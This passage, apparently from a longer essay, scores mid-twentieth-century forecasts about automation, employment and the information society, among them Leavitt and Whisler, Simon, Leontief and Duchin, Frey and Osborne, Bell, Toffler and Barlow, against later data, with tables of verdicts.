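| Berger, full convergence: believers survive only as small sects in a secular world (2000) | End-state | Most people keep a religion | Wrong |

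## Forecasts that machines would end jobs and thin out management, 1950 to 2013

Clark Kerr and his co-authors expected industry to keep needing more clerks, engineers and managers. Other writers thought computers would soon do much of that work. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machinery would cause unemployment that would make the Depression "seem a pleasant joke". Over the next four decades, several theorists turned this worry into predictions specific enough to test, the first of which was about managers.

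### Leavitt and Whisler on middle managers

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two American professors of management, published "Management in the 1980's" in 1958. They used the new term "information technology" for a combination of fast computers, mathematical planning methods and programs that would simulate human thinking.

Large companies were then handing decisions down to their divisions and hiring middle managers to keep track of them. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to reverse this. Middle managers spent much of their time collecting information from below, summarising it for their superiors and passing instructions back down. If a computer did that, top executives could run the company from the centre again. A few middle managers would join the top group, but most would be left with routine work, lower status and lower pay. Leavitt and Whisler compared the new organisation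 chart to a football balanced on the point of a church bell.

*The Impact of Computers on Management*, a 1960s volume edited by Charles Myers, one of Kerr's co-authors, cites the article as a forecast that extended the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s. But the number of managers grew. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, show that the United States had 8.1 million managers and administrators in 1972 and 11.5 million in 1982, a rise of 42 per cent, while total employment rose by 21 per cent. By 2000 there were nearly 20 million, on a somewhat wider official definition. These figures include shopkeepers and chief executives, so they can't show exactly what happened to middle managers, but it is hard to see how their number could have fallen much while the total grew so fast.

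The forecast looked better in the 1980s, when many large companies laid off managers and some business writers called the 1958 article visionary. In *The Coming of the New Organization* (Harvard Business Review, 1988), Peter Drucker predicted that within twenty years a typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. In 2008 the country had more managers than in 1988.

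Researchers who studied organisations disagreed about whether computers reduced the number of managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed sixteen studies, of which seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Whisler's own interviews at 19 insurance companies found that computers had reduced the levels of management and centralised decisions. Another study found that American industries that invested more in computers between 1975 and 1985 employed fewer managers. But a shoe manufacturer that computerised its planning cut its clerical staff by 17 per cent and increased its number of managers by more than 22 per cent. In 53 state employment agencies, computers took over routine tasks from junior managers, and their superiors then delegated some of their own work to them.

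Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for an increase in middle managers was somewhat stronger, but they declined to draw a firm conclusion, partly because few of the studies said clearly who counted as a middle manager. They suggested that the effect of computers depends on who controls them and how much the organisation already centralises its other decisions. Top executives can use computers to do without managers whose reports they distrust, while middle managers who control the computers can use them to enlarge their own departments. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a later survey of 155 city governments, found a pattern that fits this explanation. Computer use was associated with fewer middle managers in cities that centralised authority and with more in cities that did not. A survey can't rule out that the centralised cities would have cut their managers anyway, but the pattern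 explains why earlier studies contradicted each other.

The claim that middle management would shrink by the 1980s is therefore wrong, but the claim that control would return to the top is partly right, because it did in some organisations. The evidence on routine work is thinner but mostly goes against Leavitt and Whisler. In a survey that Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe, 75 middle managers in 14 organisations reported that office automation had made their work more demanding and more interesting. People may describe their own jobs too favourably, but a study of eight companies in different industries also found that managers' jobs had become broader and more complex.

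### Simon and comparative advantage

In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and his colleague Allen Newell wrote that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgement and intuition. *The Impact of Computers on Management* quotes the passage.

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but that book reprinted lectures from 1960, so the twenty years could end in 1980 or 1985. The later date is fairer because Simon republished the sentence in 1965 without shortening the deadline. Measured from 1985, he was at least forty years too early. Computers that year could play respectable chess, but no machine could clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary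 conversation.

He did not expect mass unemployment, though. He argued that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, meaning the jobs in which they were most productive relative to machines.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or give 6 haircuts, while a worker can write 2 reports or give 1 haircut. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each haircut, while a worker gives up only 2. If the machine spends an hour cutting hair instead of writing reports, it frees six barbers, who can write only 12 reports between them. The economy gets the same number of haircuts and 48 fewer reports, so it makes sense for the barbers to keep cutting hair.

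The example also gives a limit on wages. If a report sells for $1, an hour of machine time is worth $60. Write *r* for the cost of an hour of machine time, *h* for what a worker produces in an hour at some task, and *m* for what the machine produces. An employer who could hire either will pay the worker at most

*w* = *r* × *h* ÷ *m*.

For haircuts this is 60 × 1 ÷ 6 = $10 an hour. For reports it is 60 × 2 ÷ 60 = $2, so the worker cuts hair.

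Now suppose companies build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs $6. A report then costs 10 cents and a haircut $1, so the barber earns at most $1 an hour. That still buys as many reports and haircuts as before. But food and housing depend on land and energy, which may not get cheaper, and machines may compete for them too. If the barber needs $5 an hour for food and rent, he still has a comparative advantage in cutting hair but can no longer earn enough to live on.

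Comparative advantage therefore stops protecting wages when a machine can do even the worker's best task for less than the worker needs to live on. In a 1983 article quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the economist Wassily Leontief illustrated the danger with horses. A farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less oats. Horses could still pull a plough, but their work was worth less than it cost to keep them.

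Simon's forecast of full employment was partly right. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985, but unemployment also rose, from 5.5 to 7.2 per cent. The forecast could count as right if judged in 2000, when unemployment was 4.0 per cent. Neither date tests his more interesting idea, that people would keep their jobs even when machines could do everything, because machines could not do everything by then.

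Simon also named the work that people would keep, much of it physical work in rough or irregular surroundings and service that depends on meeting people face to face. Service jobs grew by 25 per cent between 1972 and 1982, according to Hunt and Hunt, slightly faster than employment as a whole. But the number of labourers grew by only 6.5 per cent, while the number of professional and technical workers grew by 47 per cent. His claim was only partly right, because employment grew fastest in jobs that required the kinds of thinking he expected computers to master.

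### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 more than thirty scientists, writers and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, who later wrote *Do Machines Make History?* The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery.

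The signatories believed that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Most families could buy goods only if a member had a job, so the signatories expected poverty alongside idle factories. They called on the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. This recommendation relied on two predictions, that jobs would become scarce and that what they called the "income-through-jobs link" would break.

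American unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent by the end of the decade, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the automation debate then faded. A presidential commission had already concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The signatories set no deadline, but twenty years seems a reasonable period over which to judge a change they thought had already begun. By 1984 unemployment had climbed back to 7.5 per cent, after a severe recession. The share of people with a job is a better measure because it moves less with the business cycle. It rose from about 56 per cent of Americans aged 16 and over in 1964 to about 60 per cent in 1984 and 64 per cent in 2000.

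This average hides a decline among men. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from about 97 per cent in 1964 to about 92 per cent in 2000, while women's employment rose sharply. Automation may have put some of these men out of work, although other changes, including wider access to disability benefits, probably contributed. The decline was still much smaller than the general shortage of jobs that the memorandum predicted.

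The link between jobs and income did not break either, and most working-age families continued to live on their earnings. Government benefits roughly doubled as a share of personal income by 2000, but most of the money went to pensions and health care. The House of Representatives passed a modest guaranteed income in 1970, but it failed in the Senate.

The memorandum went wrong partly because cybernation did not speed up production as expected. Output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year in the quarter-century after the war, but only about half as fast between 1973 and 1995. The signatories also concentrated on how machines replace labour in a task and gave much less weight to how automation can raise demand for labour elsewhere.

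Autor and Salomons, in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, list four ways automation can make up for the jobs it removes. An industry that automates may sell more, the industries that supply it or buy from it may expand, production may shift towards other industries that employ more people, and higher incomes may raise spending in general. Using four decades of data from several countries, they found that employment fell in the industries that automated, but gains elsewhere made up for the loss. Labour's share of income did not recover similarly, so workers as a group can keep their jobs and still get a smaller part of what the economy produces.

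American finance was probably the heaviest user of office automation in the 1970s, yet it employed 743,000 more clerks in 1982 than in 1972. Hunt and Hunt calculated that the fall in clerks' share of the industry's workforce would, on its own, have eliminated 138,000 clerical jobs. But growth in the whole economy added 424,000, and finance's faster-than-average growth added another 457,000.

New tasks can also use up the labour that a machine saves. Hunt and Hunt give the example of word processors, which made retyping so easy that people could ask for more drafts. Even so, the gains may not always exceed the losses, and a dismissed clerk may not get one of the new jobs.

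### Leontief and Duchin's model

In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, Leontief and Duchin (1986) estimated how computers would change American employment by 2000. They used a method of tracing how industries depend on one another, for which Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics. Theirs was the most careful of the four theories because a reader could see how each assumption affected the result.

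The model works roughly as follows:

1. Record how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of output.
2. Decide how much of each product households, government and other final buyers will want.
3. Work out how much every industry must produce to satisfy those buyers and supply the other industries, including those that build new equipment.
4. Multiply each industry's output by the number of workers in each occupation that it needs per unit.
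5. Change the figures for purchases and workers to allow for computers and robots, and repeat the calculation.

If *A* is the table of purchases, *y* is final demand and *x* is the list of outputs, then *x* = *Ax* + *y*, ignoring investment in new equipment. Solving for *x* gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying *x* by the labour needed per unit of output gives employment in each occupation.

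A two-industry example makes this easier to follow. Suppose that $1 of machinery requires 20 cents of steel, that $1 of steel requires 10 cents of machinery, and that final buyers want $98 million of machinery. If *M* and *S* are the outputs of machinery and steel in millions of dollars, then

*M* = 98 + 0.1*S* and *S* = 0.2*M*,

which gives *M* = 100 and *S* = 20. If machinery needs 4 clerks for every $1 million of output and steel needs 5, the economy employs 400 + 100 = 500 clerks. If computers halve the number of clerks that each industry needs, only 250 remain.

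That last figure assumes demand stays the same. If lower costs led buyers to want 10 per cent more machinery, the two industries would employ 275 clerks. *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987) criticised the real model for leaving this effect out. The model distinguished 53 occupations and included the extra work of building computers, but it took consumer and government demand as given, so cheaper goods could not increase sales.

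Hunt and Hunt had a more basic complaint about the model's inputs. The model assumed that word processors would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500 per cent. That figure came from a short, unsigned article in a trade journal and was five times more optimistic than the other articles that Leontief and Duchin cited. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that only computers and related equipment would improve. On that assumption, farms would need many more workers to feed a growing population, so the model projected a revival in farm jobs that nobody expected. Employment in farming, forestry and fishing instead fell from 3.7 million in 1983 to 3.4 million in 2000.

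The two economists did not expect mass unemployment by 2000, as long as workers could move into the occupations that needed them. They estimated that fast automation would cut the labour needed to produce the same goods by about a tenth. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because it would require knowing how much labour the United States would have needed if it had stopped adopting computers in 1980. Their projections for particular occupations are easier to check.

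| Occupational group | Share of US employment, 1978 | Projection for 2000 with fast automation | Actual share, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 16% | 20% | 19% |
| Clerical workers | 18% | 11% | 14%, or about 16% with cashiers |
| Managers | 10% | 7% | 15%, or about 11% without accountants and similar specialists |

The last column gives alternatives because the government reclassified occupations in the early 1980s. Hunt and Hunt point out that this change moved 1.65 million cashiers out of the clerical category.

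The projection for professionals was close, but their share had been rising for decades, so extending the trend would have done about as well. The projection for managers was wrong on either count. The clerical projection overshot, but it is the most impressive of the three because Leontief and Duchin correctly expected the rise in clerks' share of employment to reverse. That share had grown from 12 per cent of American workers in 1950 to almost 20 per cent in 1980, and government forecasters expected it to remain about a fifth until 1995.

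Their critics, Hunt and Hunt, did worse on secretaries. They were sure that the number would increase, but it fell from 3.9 million in 1983 to 2.6 million in 2000. They were probably right that the evidence for the 500 per cent figure was poor, and right that growth in finance had so far made up for the jobs lost to automation. But they were writing just as personal computers were letting managers and professionals type their own letters.

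Leontief was more alarming in his popular articles. In 1982 he wrote in *Scientific American* that unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next. The rate was above 10 per cent from September 1982 to June 1983, but Conversable Economist notes that it later fell to 5.5 per cent or lower in several periods. Like Burnham and Goode, Leontief had mistaken current conditions for a lasting trend.

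Leontief's worry about income has held up better. Like Keynes, he hoped that people would share the gains through shorter hours, and he also wanted them to receive more income from capital. He pointed to a prosperous Iowa farm family that had grown richer as machines replaced much of its labour, because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist replies that about 90 per cent of the family's neighbours had to leave farming over the same fifty years. The reply is fair, but it strengthens Leontief's point that a machine's effect on a family depends heavily on whether the family owns it.

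### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The tally of twenty theories excludes this estimate because the period Frey and Osborne had in mind has not ended. It became the best-known number in the debate, and other researchers have tested it.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) explains how Frey and Osborne arrived at their figure of 47 per cent. They and a group of machine-learning experts chose 70 occupations and judged that, given enough data, computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in 37 of them. They then fitted a statistical model to these judgements, based on nine features of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.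 The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more.

The share of jobs rated at high risk depends heavily on the choice of 0.7 as the threshold. Coelli and Borland found that the share was 64 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 and 31 per cent with 0.9. They also doubted some of the experts' original answers, such as classing accountants and auditors as fully automatable when those jobs include interviewing staff and advising on financial systems.

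Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could do, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", although they also suggested, somewhat inconsistently, that machines would probably replace workers in the highest-scoring occupations relatively soon. Their estimate was not a forecast that 47 per cent of Americans would lose their jobs. Even complete automation of those occupations could leave total employment unchanged if people found other work.

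Some of the tests treat the 2013 estimate as a forecast that jobs would disappear, not just that they could be automated. ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 article from a Washington technology think tank, describes it as a prediction that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs. The article cites the 16 million jobs the economy had added since 2013, but that is weak evidence against a claim about what could technically be automated. Its comparison of occupations is more useful. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk list, rose by 16.4 per cent between 2013 and 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, fell by 8.9 per cent. Across all the occupations, higher risk went with slightly worse job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26 in size. On a simple straight-line fit, the risk score would account for about 7 per cent of the differences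 in job growth between occupations.

Coelli and Borland asked only whether high-risk occupations grew more slowly than others, which is fairer to Frey and Osborne. Between 2013 and 2018, employment rose by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the rest. But economists already knew that routine work was vulnerable to computers, and once Coelli and Borland allowed for whether an occupation was mainly routine, the risk score added no useful information. Personal care aides, who were rated high-risk, nearly doubled in number to more than two million.

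The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as at risk, including lorry drivers, cashiers and lawyers. Together they accounted for 31.2 million jobs in 2008 and 33.5 million in 2019, almost the same share of all jobs in both years. Within the group, the number of telemarketers halved between 2008 and 2018, while the number of interpreters and translators grew by half.

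These results are strong evidence against a wave of job losses in the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate, because companies may be slow to adopt machines that can do a job, and because the estimate's two decades run until 2033. The tests also end before AI chatbots came into wide use, and studies of jobs since then have given mixed results.

### Omissions and verdicts

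Leavitt and Whisler left out the personal computer, which gave computing power to the middle managers they expected to disappear. The Triple Revolution did not predict that women would keep moving into paid work, although they were already doing so in 1964. Leontief and Duchin modelled the effects of computers but not the growth of imports and overseas production, which also changed the mix of American jobs.

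Simon and "The Triple Revolution" also failed to predict that the pay gap between more and less educated workers would widen from about 1980. They disagreed about whether people would have jobs, and said too little about what those jobs would pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that economists' main explanation for the wider gap was that computers raised demand for educated workers, so a theory of automation should have been able to account for it.

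| Claim, with the date used for scoring | Kind | Simple baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler: computers shrink middle management (1989) | Trend | Companies go on adding managers | Wrong |
| Leavitt and Whisler: control returns to top executives (1989) | Power | Companies go on handing decisions to divisions | Partly right |
| Leavitt and Whisler: much managerial work becomes routine (1989) | Mechanism | Managers' work stays as varied as in 1958 | Wrong |
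| Simon: machines can do any work that people can do (1985) | Capability | Machines stay limited to narrow tasks | Wrong |
| Simon: full employment continues (1985) | Trend | Unemployment stays near 5.5 per cent | Partly right |
| Simon: people keep mainly rough physical work and personal service (1985) | Mechanism | The shift to professional and office work continues | Partly right |
| Triple Revolution: jobs become scarce (1984) | Trend | About 56 per cent of people have jobs, as in 1964 | Wrong |
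| Triple Revolution: jobs stop being the main source of income (1984) | End-state | Most working-age families live on earnings | Wrong |
| Leontief and Duchin: professionals rise to 20 per cent of workers (2000) | Trend | Their share keeps rising | Right, like the baseline |
| Leontief and Duchin: clerks fall to 11 per cent of workers (2000) | Trend | Their share keeps rising | Partly right |
| Leontief and Duchin: managers fall to 7 per cent of workers (2000) | Trend | Their share stays near 10 per cent | Wrong |

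## The information society and the internet, 1962 to 2000

Norbert Wiener, Herbert Simon and Wassily Leontief thought of the computer mainly as a machine that does people's work. Marshall McLuhan, Daniel Bell, Alvin Toffler, John Perry Barlow and Frances Cairncross were more interested in what happens when information becomes important and cheap to send. They expected this to change which jobs matter, where people work and who can tell them what to do.

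### McLuhan and the global village

McLuhan, who taught English literature in Toronto, argued in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964) that the form of a medium affects people more than its content does. He thought printed books had trained Europeans to read alone, to reason in straight lines and to identify with everyone who read the same language, which encouraged individualism and nationalism. He concluded that electronic media were turning the world into a "global village", because television and the telephone involve everyone at once, as gossip does in a village.

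Marshall McLuhan was right about the "global village" if the phrase means that people everywhere can watch the same event as it happens. Hundreds of millions of people watched the moon landing in 1969. But predicting this took little foresight, because a satellite carried the first live television pictures across the Atlantic in 1962, the year of his first book on the subject. He was mostly wrong if the phrase means that people across the world know each other as villagers do. The economist Michael Bailey and his colleagues found in 2018 that, in the average American county, more than half of people's Facebook friends lived within 50 miles.

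McLuhan wrote in 1962 that terror would be normal in a global village, and he later said that such a village guaranteed disagreement. Many readers nevertheless took the phrase as a promise of harmony. Peace and conflict both fit the theory, so it is too vague to test.

McLuhan was more definite about transport. In 1964 he expected electronic successors to the car to appear within about a decade. Bell reported in *Daedalus* that McLuhan also thought hovercraft would make the wheel and the highway obsolete by 2000. Americans drove nearly three times as many miles in 2000 as in 1967. These errors did McLuhan's reputation little harm, and in the 1990s the technology magazine *Wired* named him its patron saint.

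### Bell and the Commission on the Year 2000

Bell was a sociologist at Columbia University when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked him to chair its Commission on the Year 2000, which first met in October 1965. The social psychologist Lawrence Frank had proposed the commission, hoping it would develop a new political philosophy. Bell, more modestly, wanted the country to see its problems coming. He was appalled that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if they were new. He warned that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology, and said the commission's job was to describe alternatives rather than make predictions.

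Bell thought the United States would probably have a national computer system that people would use for library searches, shopping and billing, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. By 2000, more than 40 million American homes had internet access. Bell was right about the uses, but his number was too low by a factor of roughly a thousand.

The same essay outlined Bell's main theory, which he published in full as *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* in 1973. Mills (2024), in *The Arrival of Post-Industrial Society*, divides the theory into four parts: services overtake the production of goods, scientific knowledge becomes the main source of economic growth, governments and companies need experts to make policy, and a class of professional and technical workers gains status. Bell also expected politics to decide more of what markets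 had decided before.

### What happened to American jobs

Bell's forecast about jobs is the easiest to check because he gave dates. According to Kumar's critical study *Prophecy and Progress* (1977), Bell expected professional and technical workers to be the second-largest occupational group in the United States by 1980, behind clerks, and the largest by the end of the century.

Both predictions came true. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) reported that professional and technical jobs grew by 36.3 per cent between 1972 and 1980, while all jobs grew by 19.1 per cent. That made professionals the second-largest group. Around 2000, Bureau figures showed 26.2 million professionals and technicians, about 19 per cent of all workers, compared with 20.3 million managers and 18.6 million clerks. The Bureau's *Distribution of employment from the 2002 to the 1990 Census Occupational Classification*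 shows that professionals are also the largest group under the newer categories, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two classifications is used.

Extending past trends would not have given the same answer. Between 1960 and 1973 professionals rose from 11.4 to 14.0 per cent of workers, or 0.2 points a year, and clerks rose from 14.8 to 17.2 per cent, or about 0.185 points a year. Continuing both lines for 27 years gives

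professionals: 14.0 + 27 × 0.2 = 19.4 per cent,

clerks: 17.2 + 27 × 0.185 = 22.2 per cent.

The first figure is almost exactly right, but the second is far too high. Together they would have left clerks in the lead, so Bell's forecast was more accurate than the simple baseline.

| Share of US employment | 1973 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **By sector, payroll jobs outside farming** | | |
| Services, including government | 68% | 86% |
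| Manufacturing | 26% | 8% |
| **By occupation, all workers** | | |
| Professional and technical | 14% | about 25% |
| Managers and administrators | 10% | about 19% |
| Clerical | 17% | about 10% |
| Manual workers outside services and farming | 35% | about 21% |
| Service workers, such as cooks and cleaners | 13% | about 17% |

Because accountants now count as managers, the table somewhat understates the growth of professional work.

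Bell was less accurate about factories. He thought that by 2000 factory workers might be as small a share of the workforce as farmers were when he was writing, about 4 per cent. Production workers still made up nearly 8 per cent of the workforce around 2000 and about 5 per cent in 2024. But he was right about the direction, which his critics could reasonably doubt at the time. Kumar pointed out that industry had employed about a third of American workers for most of the century, and that services had grown because people left farming. That was true in 1977, but manufacturing's share of jobs has fallen a great deal since then.

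### Were the new jobs really new?

Harold Wilensky, a sociologist at Berkeley, accepted most of these numbers but denied that they showed a new kind of society. *Postindustrialism and Postmaterialism* (Wilensky, 2003) shows that white-collar and professional work was already growing between 1910 and 1950. It also shows that none of the ten largest occupations that grew substantially between 1983 and 1997 was among the high-technology jobs that people associated with the new economy. These ten occupations, which included lorry drivers, janitors, cashiers and cooks, together added 6.5 million jobs, while computer analysts and scientists added 960,000.

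This is a good argument against the popular image of an economy full of programmers, but a weaker one against Bell. Wilensky's ten occupations also included registered nurses and primary school teachers, whom the government counts as professionals, and Bell thought health and education were the main areas of growth.

Kumar's more serious objection was that the word "professional" was losing its meaning. Bell had joked that Chicago called its rubbish collectors "sanitary engineers", but he took the official categories at face value. Most of the growth was among teachers, nurses and junior social workers, who had less independence than a traditional doctor or lawyer. Employers were also treating staff with higher qualifications like factory hands. In 1971 Rolls-Royce tried to make its designers in Bristol work shifts and to set a time for each element of their work. Bell was right about the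 number of professionals, but we can infer little from it about how much control they had over their own work.

### Universities and planning

Bell cared more about knowledge than about services. In *Welcome to the post-industrial society* (Bell, 1976), he wrote that the main difference from industrial society was that innovation increasingly came from theoretical knowledge rather than "random" inventions. Nineteenth-century inventors had often built successful machines without understanding the underlying science, whereas twentieth-century chemists used a theory of large molecules to design new materials. Bell concluded that universities and research institutes would replace the business firm as society's central institution.

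The historian Christopher Lasch disagreed in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books. He noted that research budgets and universities were shrinking by 1973, and took this as a sign that short-term political decisions had caused their earlier growth. He was wrong, as American spending on research and development rose from about 2.3 per cent of national income in 1973 to about 3.5 per cent in 2022, and the share of adults with a degree roughly tripled.

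Companies did not give way to universities. They carried out about 70 per cent of American research and development, measured by spending, in 1973 and nearly 80 per cent in 2022, while universities carried out about a tenth in both years. Theoretical knowledge did become more important, and companies responded by hiring the people who had it. Bell's claim about universities is still partly right, because they do almost half of the country's basic research and many new industries have relied on it.

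His forecast about planning proved wrong. He wrote in 1967, when many people believed that economists had learned to steer the economy, that politics would increasingly make decisions that had been left to markets. By 1975 the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. Within a few years the government stopped setting air fares and lorry rates, and Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan then won elections promising to reduce the role of the state.

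Mills agrees that Bell failed to foresee Thatcher and Reagan but defends him on planning. He says Bell meant that governments would rely on technical analysis, not that they would run the economy from the centre, and he points out that American agencies still have to weigh costs and benefits and assess environmental effects. That is true, but Bell also predicted that political decisions would increasingly replace market ones. Mills adds that Bell treated politics as separate from economic structure, so a post-industrial country could have almost any kind of government. If so, the theory is little help in predicting politics, and Bell shouldn't have used it to forecast a shift towards political decisions. That forecast was wrong as of 2000, though a reader who gives more weight to environmental and health regulation could call it partly right.

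Admirers and critics have mostly judged different parts of Bell's book. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right*, a 1999 review, called his picture of society "essentially correct", and he was right about jobs. Mills is most impressed by Bell's warning that education would become a dividing line and that people without it would turn against experts. That warning looks better now than in 1999, because having a degree has become one of the best predictors of how white Americans vote. But the student protests had already happened when Bell was writing, and the British sociologist Michael Young had imagined a revolt against the educated in a satire published in 1958.

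### The repeated forecast that experts will rule

Lasch placed Bell in a long line of writers, including Thorstein Veblen and James Burnham, who expected people with technical knowledge to take power. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power in large companies had passed to the "technostructure", the engineers, planners and other specialists whose combined knowledge companies needed to make decisions. He thought shareholders had become almost irrelevant, and that big companies could plan their sales years ahead because advertising let them manage their customers.

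| Forecast | Who would gain power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Veblen, 1921 | Engineers | American engineers never tried, and Stalin's government put Soviet ones on trial |
| Burnham, 1941 | Managers | Party leaders gave them orders in communist countries, and owners could still dismiss them elsewhere |
| Galbraith, 1967 | Specialists inside large companies | From the 1980s investors bought up large companies, sold off divisions and cut head-office staff |
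| Bell, as many readers took him, 1973 | Scientists, engineers and economists | Their numbers grew, but politicians and owners kept the final decisions |

Bell's position is hard to pin down. Dissent's *On Post-Human Society* took him to mean that trained specialists, rather than wealthy owners, would make society's decisions. He did write that power was shifting as technical competence became "the overriding consideration" in key institutions. But he also wrote, in the same book, that experts lacked the "power to say 'yes' or 'no,' which is where real power lies", so it would be unfair to mark him wrong separately for predicting rule by experts. The sociologist Lewis Coser (1974) saw a different problem with this denial, asking in *The Politics of the Future* how universities could be the central institution of a society if they had no political influence.

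Lasch gave the best explanation of why the forecast kept failing. He wrote that theorists of the new class deduce "political power from functional indispensability", meaning they assume whoever is needed must be in charge. The American government needed physicists to build the atomic bomb, just as General Motors needed assembly workers to build cars, but neither group ran the organisation that needed it. In Bell's own history of the bomb, generals and politicians made the important decisions. John Goldthorpe later made a similar objection to Clark Kerr's theory.

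A second reason, according to Bell, was that the experts had too little in common to act as a class. An engineer at an oil company, a government economist and a professor of classics have different employers and usually different politics, and they share little beyond a belief in education. An employer can therefore replace one specialist with another, or ignore all of them, without facing united opposition.

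Experts have sometimes gained real authority. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and many other countries have made their central banks independent. By 2002 all nine members of the Chinese Communist Party's top committee had trained as engineers, which Veblen would have welcomed. But British politicians could take back control of interest rates by passing a law, and the Chinese engineers had risen through the party. Wilensky found that experts have the most influence in countries such as Sweden and Austria, where governments bargain with national organisations of employers and unions, and less in the United States, where power is scattered. So experts' influence seems to depend more on political institutions than on how much technical knowledge a society uses.

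### Toffler and the electronic cottage

The journalist Alvin Toffler reached far more readers than Bell. In *The Third Wave* (1980) he described a first wave of change that brought farming, a second that brought industry and a third, then beginning, that would bring an information society. He thought industry had made everything large, standardised and centralised, including factories, television networks and nation-states, and that computers would break these up.

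Toffler's "electronic cottage" was a home where people would work at a computer instead of travelling to an office. He wrote that if even 10 to 20 per cent of workers made this move over the next twenty to thirty years, the change would transform the economy and cities, so 2010 is a fair date to check whether they did. The share of Americans who worked mainly at home had fallen from about 7 per cent in 1960, when many of them were farmers, to 2.3 per cent in 1980. It then rose, as he expected, but only to 4.3 per cent in 2010.

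The share working from home reached 18 per cent in 2021, during the Covid pandemic, and was still about 13 per cent in 2024. The forecast was wrong by its deadline, but another decade or so would have made it look quite good. Fast home internet and video calls had been available for years before the pandemic, but most employers made little use of them and changed their minds only after they had to try remote work. Some people who tried it early disliked it. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions includes a 1990s magazine writer who was living the "electronic cottage" dream and begged someone to "unwire me before it's too late".

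Toffler was right that mass media would break up. Three networks had about nine-tenths of the American prime-time television audience in 1980 and about a third by 2005. Cable television was already spreading when he wrote, but the networks had hardly begun to lose viewers, so his prediction was more accurate than a forecast of no change.

Toffler also expected the nation-state to lose power both to international bodies and to its own regions, and he was partly right. Some power did shift this way in western Europe, where twelve countries had replaced their currencies with the euro by 2002 and Scotland got its own parliament in 1999. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia also broke apart, but into new nation-states. The United Nations had 154 members in 1980 and 192 in 2010, and governments in rich countries on average collected a larger share of national income than before.

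### Barlow and governments online

John Perry Barlow wrote lyrics for the rock band the Grateful Dead and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In February 1996 he published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" to protest a new American law against indecent material on the internet. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear.

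The claim was plausible in 1996 because the internet breaks a message into small packets that can take many routes, and people in any country can read a website hosted in another. A government could close a newspaper by seizing its presses, but Barlow and his friends thought blocking one online copy would only lead people to another. In a 1994 article quoted in the Elon collection, Barlow predicted that the ever-changing works of the future would exist "beyond the reach of copyright".

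He overlooked the people and companies that the network depends on. Users have bodies, bank accounts and home addresses, and they connect through companies that own cables and need licences. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop French users from buying Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Yahoo said this was technically impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify most French users from their internet addresses. The following year, American record companies used the courts to shut down Napster, a service for swapping music files. China blocks thousands of foreign sites and requires its own internet companies to censor their users.

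Barlow's claim that users had nothing to fear from governments was wrong. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil liberties, reported in 2024 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fourteenth year in a row. In about three-quarters of the 72 countries it covered, the authorities had arrested people for what they said online. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries that year. Governments can't stop everything, though, and many people still evade censorship or share pirated films.

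Barlow's second claim was that anyone, anywhere, would be able to express any belief without being forced into silence. The internet did give billions of people a cheap way to publish, but police could still arrest them for what they published. In 1997 the Supreme Court, part of the government whose authority Barlow had rejected, struck down most of the indecency law he opposed.

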